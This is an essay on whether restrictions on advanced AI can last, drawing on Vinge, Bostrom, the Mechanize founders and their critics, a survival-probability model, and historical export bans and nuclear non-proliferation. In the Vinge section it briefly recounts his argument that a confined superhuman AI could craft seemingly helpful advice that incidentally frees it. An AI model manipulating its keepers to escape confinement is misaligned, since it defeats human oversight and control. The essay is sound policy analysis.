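# Can restrictions on advanced AI hold? The argument that people will always find a way around them

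## The argument and its premises

Governments restrict technologies they consider dangerous. They have used treaties for chemical and nuclear weapons, statutes for human cloning, and export licences for the chips that train AI systems. A restriction is any rule, treaty, licence or other control meant to stop or limit the making, spread or use of a technology. As AI systems have grown more capable, people have proposed stricter limits on them, up to an international halt on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

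Many people doubt that such limits can hold. Someone with enough motive, they argue, will find a gap in the rules, break them in secret, or wait until progress makes them useless. The doubt comes from people who fear advanced AI as well as from people who sell it. It also has practical weight, since a government that shares it has little reason to write rules and some reason to race. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

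1. The technology gives a large advantage to whoever has it.
2. Many actors (states, companies, individuals) want that advantage.
3. Rules are fixed and incomplete, while the ingenuity of people who want to get round them is not.
4. One success is enough to defeat the restriction.
5. So every restriction fails in time.

There is plenty of evidence that AI offers an advantage and that people want it. Quartz summarised a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as arguing that the prize is so large that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, cited a September 2026 Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, who heads the rival company OpenAI, had told employees the firm was open to slowing but worried that competitors would not coordinate. When Amodei called for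 a slowdown that month, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The premise that rules stay fixed is harder to grant, because legislatures amend them and inspectors learn from experience. Whether one successful evasion is enough depends on what it yields. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can copy them like any other file, whereas smuggling a thousand chips yields only those thousand chips.

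### Four ways a restriction fails

"Getting round" a restriction can mean several things, which a hypothetical law helps to distinguish. Suppose a country requires a licence to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power (compute).

A developer who trains two models, each just under the limit, and runs them together as one system has used a **loophole**, obeying the wording of the law but defeating its purpose. A developer who trains above the limit in an undeclared data centre has committed **evasion**, which means breaking the rule in secret. If the legislature repeals the law, or the country openly leaves a treaty that required it, the failure is an **exit**. The last possibility is **erosion**, which requires no misconduct or repeal. Researchers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result, so after some years a model well under the limit can do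 whatever had worried the legislators.

These failures call for different remedies. Legislators can close a loophole by redrafting the law, or by forbidding a purpose instead of setting a number. Inspectors can counter evasion, as can anyone able to make secret work expensive or conspicuous. Officials can counter erosion by lowering the limit every few years, but only until the law starts to cover ordinary computing. Exit takes very little ingenuity, since a state can leave a treaty simply by deciding to, so the only remedy is to make staying worth more than leaving. The premise about fixed rules and free ingenuity therefore describes loopholes and erosion well, evasion partly, and exit hardly at all.

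### Vinge, Bostrom and Mechanize

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave an early statement of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and asked whether anyone could prevent it. He allowed that it might prove impossible to build, but said that if it was possible it would happen, even if every government in the world understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors, so passing a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

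That reason fits a law that one country passes alone. Vinge also applies it to the case in which all governments are afraid, where it fits less well. If they all forbid the work, "someone else" can only be a party that breaks the ban or withdraws from it, and Vinge offers no separate argument about how likely either is.

Vinge applied the same reasoning to restrictions on the machine itself. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman systems and using their results safely. Vinge answered that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers could spend years of its own time devising helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Vinge argued that building rules into the mind would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker machine, and competition would favour unrestrained ones. Vinge ended by conceding that people set the process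 in motion and have some freedom to choose the initial conditions, even if the right choice is hard to identify.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the idea more carefully as the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that neglect of a capability does not last, because either researchers reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding erodes the difficulty of the neglected route until a tiny effort suffices.

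Bostrom said explicitly that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent restriction would produce that second outcome. The conjecture therefore cannot prove that permanent restrictions fail, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that they do. The conjecture also gives no dates, so a ban that held for two centuries would be consistent with it. Bostrom adds that a capability, once obtained, may never be used, which leaves room for rules on use even where rules on knowledge have failed.

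The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), make the most sweeping recent version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. Mechanize is a start-up that builds simulated workplaces and tests for training AI agents, and its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. The founders compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses.

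Much of their evidence concerns invention. Each technology depends on earlier ones (no telescopes before someone can grind lenses), and nobody designed that order. Once an invention becomes possible, it tends to come soon, often from several people at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also see the pattern in whole societies. When Hernán Cortés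 reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both sides had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

Simultaneous invention supports the premise about many actors, because it shows that losing one inventor changes little when many people are free to try. But none of these inventors was breaking a law, so the examples don't show what happens when a restriction applies to all of them. The GPT-4 example slightly weakens the argument, because if the date of a model depends on when enough chips exist, whoever controls the chip supply has some control over that date.

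Barnett and colleagues concede that regulators have held back nuclear power, but say this was possible because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also produce electricity. They argue that the proper test is a technology with no substitute, and cite nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them. They also cite three other restrictions they consider failures: Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American limits on encryption software in the 1990s.

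Proponents of the argument acknowledge that human cloning is a difficult case for it. Nobody has cloned a human, although by their account it has been feasible for about a generation. They reply that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint reveals little. They therefore claim only that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They argue that AI meets this condition because a machine can in principle perform any task, and a nation that abstains will fall far behind. They also argue that AI that merely assists workers will lose out to AI that replaces them. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand cleaning robots for a thousand rooms.

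Barnett and colleagues then argue that, since full automation is coming anyway, the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others. They favour hastening it, for the sake of material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. This recommendation depends on the further claim that full automation is good and that delay therefore means lost lives and wealth. Inevitability alone does not support it, because someone can expect an event and still want it to come later, as most people do with their own deaths.

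Mechanize has an obvious interest in both claims. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* reports Besiroglu's estimate that the company's potential market is roughly $60 trillion a year, the total of all the wages that people earn. The essay closes with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs. This interest is a reason to check the reasoning closely, but it does not show where the reasoning goes wrong.

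### Replies to the Mechanize essay

The most detailed reply is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, whose title compares the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago has the opposite commercial stake, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to strengthen individual workers instead of replacing them.

Drago first disputes the historical evidence. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but did not use carts, even where they had built wide paved roads. The Incas used llamas to carry packs rather than pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. If people can leave a useful technology unused for centuries, its arrival is not inevitable. Drago anticipates the determinist reply that the wheel did eventually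 come to Mexico, and answers that if the claim sets no time limit, no evidence could count against it.

Drago's second objection is that the claim narrows halfway through the essay. Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist. After discussing nuclear power and cloning, they claim this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. The claim then becomes circular, because anyone can conclude from a technology's absence that its advantage was never decisive. The objection is fair for the historical cases but weaker for AI, because the labs, the governments and Drago all grant in advance that AI's advantage is large. The narrowing also leaves Barnett and colleagues with less evidence. Jet engines, telephones and Aztec street grids no longer bear on the claim, which now rests on the handful of cases in which someone tried to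 restrict a technology of great and immediate value.

Drago disputes the view that nobody can steer technology by citing technologies that people deliberately brought forward. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. The United States went to the moon for reasons that had little to do with profit. The AI industry itself grew out of choices that were not obviously profitable. For example, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and donors funded the launch of OpenAI as a nonprofit. AI companies also depend on so few people that Meta reportedly offered a billion dollars to one researcher, who declined. Drago concludes that Mechanize argues for inevitability because it needs recruits, much as Calvin preached to convert people whose fate was supposedly settled.

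These examples are evidence against the claim that the order and timing of inventions are fixed. But none of them is a ban that held, and speeding up one technology is different from stopping another. The solar case comes closest to one, because a good substitute weakens the motive to get around a restriction on the original. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about nuclear power. The disagreement is over whether AI that assists people could be a good enough substitute for AI that replaces them, and as Drago says, neither side can guarantee the answer.

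Another objection is that history sometimes depends on single decisions. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. If there are enough such moments, small differences could add up and technology could develop very differently. But Petrov's decision concerned the use of a weapon that already existed, and examples from invention tend to show that contingent events affect when a technology spreads more than whether it does. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it transformed Europe first, partly because it suits a short alphabet better than thousands of characters. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but navies didn't use such craft in combat for well over a century. Both technologies eventually spread, though when, where and for whose benefit depended a good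 deal on what people did.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

This debate conflates two claims. The strong claim is that no restriction can last, so writing one is wasted effort. The weak claim is that a restriction may hold for a time, perhaps a long time, but can only cause delay. Vinge makes the strong claim in his sentence about laws. Barnett and colleagues sound equally absolute in places, but they defend the weak claim, since they accept that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible and deny only that people can forgo it entirely.

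The word "only" implies a judgement about how much time is worth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In Amodei's view, that had changed by September 2026, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on making models reliably do what their makers intend. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation with speed limits. Amodei runs a company that would go on selling AI under those limits, so this view is not neutral. Still, it shows that a person can believe a permanent halt is infeasible and want restrictions anyway.

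A restriction that has held against people with a strong motive to break it would refute the strong claim. It would prove little against the weak claim, because the restriction could still fail. The length of the delay and how people used it are what matter for the weak claim.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

The intuition behind "someone will always find a way" has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that *n* actors each have a chance *p* of breaking through in any one year. A given actor fails in a given year with probability 1 − *p*. The restriction survives *T* years only if every actor fails in every year, which makes *nT* failures in a row, and so

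P(survival) = (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

If each of ten actors has a 1% chance per year of getting around the restriction, the exponent over 20 years is 200, and the restriction has about a 13% chance of surviving. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it has about an 82% chance. These values of *p* are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Survival over 20 years | Survival over 50 years |
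|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 61% |
| 3 | 1% | 55% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 14% | 0.7% |

The strong and weak claims differ here. For any *p* above zero, the probability that a restriction survives approaches zero over time, which is the mathematical core of the idea that every restriction eventually fails. But the formula also gives the length of the delay. With ten actors, each with a 1% chance a year of getting around the restriction, the probability of survival falls to one half after about 7 years. At 0.1%, it takes about 69. Cutting either each actor's chance or the number of actors to a tenth makes the restriction last roughly ten times as long. This is why so much of AI policy concerns chokepoints, stages of production that only a few suppliers can perform.

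The result depends on three assumptions, and real restrictions violate all of them to some degree. One is that the actors succeed or fail independently. If all ten need the same machine from the same supplier, they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case they count as a single actor, and at a 1% annual chance of success per actor, this raises the restriction's chance of lasting 20 years from 13% to 82%. Independence is more realistic for ten teams that each need only a laptop and a published method.

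A constant *p* is no more realistic, because *p* rises as a restriction erodes and falls as officials repair it. If ten actors each start at 0.1% and their chances grow by a fifth each year, the restriction has about a 15% probability of surviving 20 years, compared with 82% if *p* stays constant. If they each start at 1% but officials close gaps fast enough to cut that chance by a tenth every year, the restriction has about a 37% probability of surviving forever. The step from "some chance every year" to "certain failure in the end" is therefore invalid unless the yearly chance stays above some fixed level. The premise that rules are fixed while ingenuity is not amounts to asserting that the chance stays above such a level.

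Uncertainty about *p* also matters. Someone who initially thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, and then sees ten actors fail for 20 years, should raise the probability that it is 0.1% to about 86%. Other things equal, then, a restriction that has long held against determined opponents is more likely to last than a new one.

Finally, the formula counts a single breach as total failure. That is reasonable for a secret that anyone can copy once it is out, but far too strict for a restriction on quantity. If ten actors each have a 1% chance of a breach per year, there will be two breaches in 20 years on average. If it takes five breaches to defeat the purpose of the restriction, its probability of surviving those 20 years is about 95% instead of 13%.

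## Two export bans that failed: British machinery and American encryption software

Two of the failures Barnett and colleagues cite were export bans. Britain tried for well over a century to stop textile machinery, and the people who could build it, from leaving the country. The United States tried in the 1990s to stop the export of strong encryption software. Neither government restricted the technology at home, so thousands of people legally owned technology they were not allowed to export.

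### What the British acts forbade

Parliament began by banning the export of stocking frames in 1696. Offenders lost the machine and paid a £40 fine, half of which went to the informer. In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith listed the penalties in force by the 1780s. Anyone who exported tools used in the textile trades lost the tools and £200, and a ship's master who knowingly carried them owed another £200. Anyone who enticed a skilled worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, rising to £1,000 and two years for a second offence. Workers already practising a trade abroad who did not return within six months of an official warning forfeited all their property in Britain and could no longer inherit there.

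In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy traced these laws through the records of the Board of Trade, the department that coordinated them. Acts of 1785 and 1786 extended the bans to equipment for metalworking, papermaking, glass, pottery and leather. Jeremy concluded that the policy grew more contradictory and less enforceable over time, although the officials showed great ingenuity.

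### Samuel Slater and the artisans

The standard example of evasion is Samuel Slater, who rose from apprentice to supervisor in a Derbyshire cotton mill and knew Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines well. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America's Cotton Revolution*, Slater memorised everything he could about the machines and sailed for New York in 1789 with no documents. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, backed him, and in 1790 they opened the state's first water-powered cotton spinning mill.

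The machinery was less secret than the story suggests, but Americans had lacked someone who knew how to make it work. Atlas Obscura points out that Arkwright had lost his patent five years before Slater left, so Slater broke the law only by taking the knowledge abroad. Brown's family firm already owned spinning machines, which Slater inspected in January 1790 and pronounced unworkable, according to EBSCO's *Slater's Spinning Mill*. Historians now think he reused parts of them, because he had Arkwright frames running within two months. American Heritage reports that people in several other states had also tried and failed to set up such machinery.

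In *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, Jeremy considered manufacturers' own secretiveness the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton machinery between Britain, France and the United States. He also found that this spread depended heavily on migrant artisans. Parliament was therefore right to care about people as much as machines, but people were very hard to stop because they could lie under oath about their trade. In one of the few documented cases, Samuel Mearbeck of Sheffield reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When customs officers there asked how he had got out without swearing falsely, he made them laugh with a line of satirical verse that blamed whoever imposes an oath.

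In May 1824 a Commons committee reported that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the ban on their emigration, and that no new law was likely to stop them, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates. The committee also heard that many wanted to come home but stayed away because they wrongly believed they would be punished, so the ban was keeping some skilled workers abroad. Parliament repealed it that year. By then France alone had as many as 1,400 British artisans, according to an estimate cited in *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution, 1860-2000* by the economic historian Gregory Clark (2002).

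### The licensing stage

Parliament kept the ban on machinery but let officials grant exceptions. In 1826 William Huskisson, who headed the Board of Trade, said they would allow the export of bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material and hold back modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity. The MP Emerson Tennent said in an 1841 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, that in practice officials passed a machine if its driving screw was an inch and a half across. This threshold rule was a poor one, because even the most ingenious machine could leave the country if it was heavy enough.

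The law also left exporters a large loophole by letting most "tools" out freely. By the 1830s these included planing machines up to thirty feet long and lathes that could finish an iron beam in hours. Foreign workshops could therefore lawfully buy the equipment to make the machinery that Britain refused to sell them. Tennent described a machine that made the brushes for preparing cotton by cutting wire, bending it and setting it into leather, 300 times a minute. He had heard that it too counted as a tool.

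Other exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately, because no single piece was a prohibited article. Hansard records a witness's boast that he could export Edinburgh Castle this way. If customs officers seized some of the parts, the owner could buy them back for a nominal sum, because they were worthless to anyone else, and then export them. Others evaded the ban outright. One man shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth as chaff cutters, which are farm tools. Another, refused a licence, told the Board of Trade that the machine would leave within 24 hours anyway. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned commentary on Jeremy's research, adds that exporters could insure illicit machinery against discovery.

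Smugglers charged 40 to 50% of a bulky machine's value, 10 to 25% for a small one and an average of 25% for a complete cotton mill, according to figures the machine-makers published. The machine-makers were lobbying for repeal, so they had good reason to make smuggling look easy. But Tennent, who was undecided about repeal, had visited Berlin and found rooms full of British textile machines or models of them. His hosts told him they received each improvement as soon as it appeared.

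### Why Parliament repealed the ban

William Gladstone, by then president of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal in August 1843. He argued that enforcement would require officers to examine every parcel leaving the country, at a cost the public would never accept. He also argued that the ban was creating the competitors it was meant to prevent. Belgian machinery exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. An Italian buyer had just told Gladstone that he had ordered from Belgium because of the British law. After the Board started granting export licences, workshops in Zurich had to compete with Lancashire and stopped making cotton machinery, according to a machine-makers' petition that Gladstone read out and Hansard records.

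Some politicians thought the ban could be enforced. The MP Charles Hindley proposed requiring machine-makers to submit regular lists of every machine they built, because their workers and neighbours always knew when one was for export. In the Lords, Earl Stanhope wanted them to report their buyers as well. This would have moved verification from the ports, where a machine could pass as scrap iron, to a much smaller number of workshops. Parliament never tried it. Decades of evasion and loopholes had made the ban seem pointless, most of the mill owners it protected had stopped defending it, and the repeal passed easily.

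### How long the British bans delayed anyone

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the bans slowed the spread of British machinery. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites Jeremy's work for the conclusion that England failed to slow the spread of its technology meaningfully. Clark says the effect of the bans is not known, but he gives the earliest use he could find of several British inventions in other countries, which allows a rough comparison.

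| Invention | Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 1772 | 1782 | 1775 |
| Water frame (Arkwright's spinning machine) | 1769 | 1779 | 1783 | 1789 |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1800 | 1799 | 1789 |
| Watt steam engine | 1775 | 1778 | 1791 | 1803 |
| Steam railway | 1825 | 1832 | 1835 | 1830 |

The three spinning machines, which the bans covered, took about 13 years on average to reach these countries. Railways took about 7, and by the 1830s Britain let steam engines and engineers leave freely. The 6-year difference is a very crude guess at the delay the bans caused. The true figure could be smaller, because war with France and slower travel also held back the earlier machines, or larger, because railways needed far more capital. Other factors mattered a great deal, since the steam engine reached France in 3 years and the United States in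 28 under the same British laws. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy likewise attributed the timing to markets and technical limits as well as to efforts to block or encourage the transfer.

The arrival of a machine also didn't immediately create an industry. According to Rosenbloom, the United States was still a minor producer of cotton textiles around 1800, a decade after Slater's mill opened, and didn't become the second largest until mid-century. In France, competition from British goods seems to have been a serious obstacle. Juhász (*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, 2015) found that regions of the French Empire that the Napoleonic Wars happened to shield from British trade expanded mechanised spinning more than regions that stayed exposed. The French could evidently get machines when using them was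 profitable.

Besides any delay it caused, the ban made machinery more expensive for foreign manufacturers. Gladstone said they had once paid 50% more than British manufacturers, when smugglers were their only suppliers, and still paid 20 to 30% more after Belgium began making its own machinery. Opponents of export had put machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods. On those figures, the ban had once added about 2.5% to the cost of foreign cloth, and by 1843 it added at most 1.5%. This gave British mill owners a small advantage over many years, but British machine-makers lost orders.

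### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each binary digit (bit) added to it doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many, far too many for any computer to search.

Until the end of 1996 the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 officials readily approved mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. This limit led to "export-grade" encryption, which would stop a casual snoop but which an intelligence agency could break.

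In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

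Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text programmers write, as a printed book. The export rules covered disks but not books, so anyone could lawfully mail the book overseas. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the working program from them. Officials could have closed this loophole only by censoring books. The distinction had already proved awkward in 1994, when officials let the textbook *Applied Cryptography* leave the country but refused to release a disk of the source code printed in it.

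Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after officials told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that making Bernstein get permission before publishing was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. A different appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The government could still regulate code, but it now had to justify those controls much as it would controls on print.

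The Clinton administration also tried to allow strong encryption without shutting out the police. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock each chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Use of the chip was voluntary, though officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the police access and keep the encryption. Few people bought phones with the chip. Anyone who wanted privacy could get PGP for free, and foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption that the US government could unlock.

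Faster computers were also making the permitted keys too weak to be useful. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations. The government began to allow 56-bit keys for companies that promised to build in access for the authorities. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals with stronger products. In January 2000 the government gave way and let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. It also let anyone publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

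### Why software was harder to hold than machines

Smuggling a cotton mill's machinery out of Britain equipped only one mill, and the smuggler took a quarter of its value as payment. A single copy of PGP taken out of the United States could supply the world, because further copies were free. The assumption that one breach is enough to defeat a restriction therefore fits PGP almost perfectly but fits British machinery badly. People can also run a program without knowing how it works, whereas Brown's machines stood idle until Samuel Slater, a skilled worker, arrived. Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption code, though running a large model takes expensive chips.

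The United States also had no secret to protect. American academics had published the main ideas of modern public encryption in the 1970s, so competent programmers in other countries could have written their own versions even if the export ban had been perfectly enforced. From 1992, PGP itself used a cipher designed in Zurich.

### Who the encryption controls delayed

After 1991, the export controls barely delayed anyone determined to get strong encryption. They caused a much longer delay for people who used whatever came with their software. The international version of Netscape's web browser, for example, used 40-bit keys for most of the later 1990s, and some Americans used it too because it was easier to download. The controls failed to keep strong encryption from hostile governments and careful criminals, but they did keep the everyday traffic of ordinary people abroad easy to read for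 several years. No public record shows how much useful intelligence this produced.

The American export controls were still weakening web security 15 years after they were relaxed in 2000. Engineers had built export-grade options into the software that secures websites, and many left them there so that old programs would still connect. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker trick a modern browser and a website into using a 512-bit export-grade key. (Keys of this type have to be much longer than the others to give the same protection.) By then anyone could break such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. The vulnerable sites had included those of the White House, the FBI and the National Security Agency, which had pressed for weak export encryption. Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack that affected about 8%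 of the million most popular websites.

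## Nuclear weapons and the limits on their spread

Customs officers could do nothing about PGP once someone had copied it abroad. Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether a restriction can hold, because building one takes several kilograms of a material that very few plants can make. Governments also have strong motives to acquire them, and Barnett and colleagues count them as evidence for their side. Nine countries have them today, 81 years after the first test.

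### Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them

A fission bomb uses uranium-235 or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so bomb-makers have to enrich it, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in thousands of centrifuges to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the spent fuel to extract it.

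The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than four fifths of its budget on making these materials and only about 4% on the laboratory that designed the weapons. Design later became even easier. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within three years. A restriction on knowledge alone would probably have failed much as the encryption controls did. But a design is useless without the material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimates that a first bomb takes about 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium.

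This chokepoint is flawed because the same plant can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. Enriching uranium to 4 or 5% for reactor fuel takes roughly two thirds of the work of reaching 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes well over nine tenths. A country with a lawful fuel plant is therefore much of the way to a bomb. Better machinery has also weakened the control by making plants smaller. The wartime enrichment building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long, while Iran fitted a centrifuge plant inside a mountain.

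### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American proposal went much further than anything governments later agreed to. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, asked the United Nations to create an international body that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the Soviet Union saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet government intended to veto it, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

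In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology, which led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. The agency had to both promote nuclear energy and detect its misuse. Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation* notes that the technology-sharing programme trained thousands of foreign scientists, many of whom later worked on secret weapons programmes at home.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, though New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* points out that the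 wording left unclear how much help suppliers owed them. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Inspections work like an audit. A non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the accounts. They aim to notice missing material before anyone can turn it into a bomb, so the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of near-weapons-grade uranium. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto, but it can't punish anyone itself.

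### Forecasts from the 1960s

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with "15 or 20 or 25 nations" holding nuclear weapons (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara (reproduced in Lavoy 2004, *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*). McNamara thought eight countries besides France, which had already tested a bomb, could test one within six years.

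| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation, in McNamara's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | built one secretly in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | never built one |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | never built one |
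| Italy | 5–6 | low | never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | never built one |

Three of the eight countries built nuclear weapons. The estimates of motive predicted the outcome better than the estimates of ability, which suggests that several of these countries would have abstained even without a treaty. McNamara also missed Pakistan and North Korea, which both later built weapons.

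Later forecasts were too gloomy as well. After India's test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the ability and incentive to follow, and an American intelligence estimate in 1982 still treated further spread as inevitable. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea followed India, according to an article on the history site Bunk, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

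Countries have abandoned more attempts to acquire nuclear weapons than most people would guess. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 16 or 17 that launched one (published summaries of the paper differ), and ten that obtained usable weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas puts the number of programmes undertaken or considered at roughly 31 to 38 and notes that governments dropped most of them. He argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember new weapons more easily than cancelled ones.

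### Whether the treaty made the difference

Six countries built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and four have done so in the 56 years since. India, Pakistan and South Africa had not joined the treaty when they built theirs, and North Korea left before it tested. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea comes closest to an exception, because it secretly separated some plutonium while still a member.

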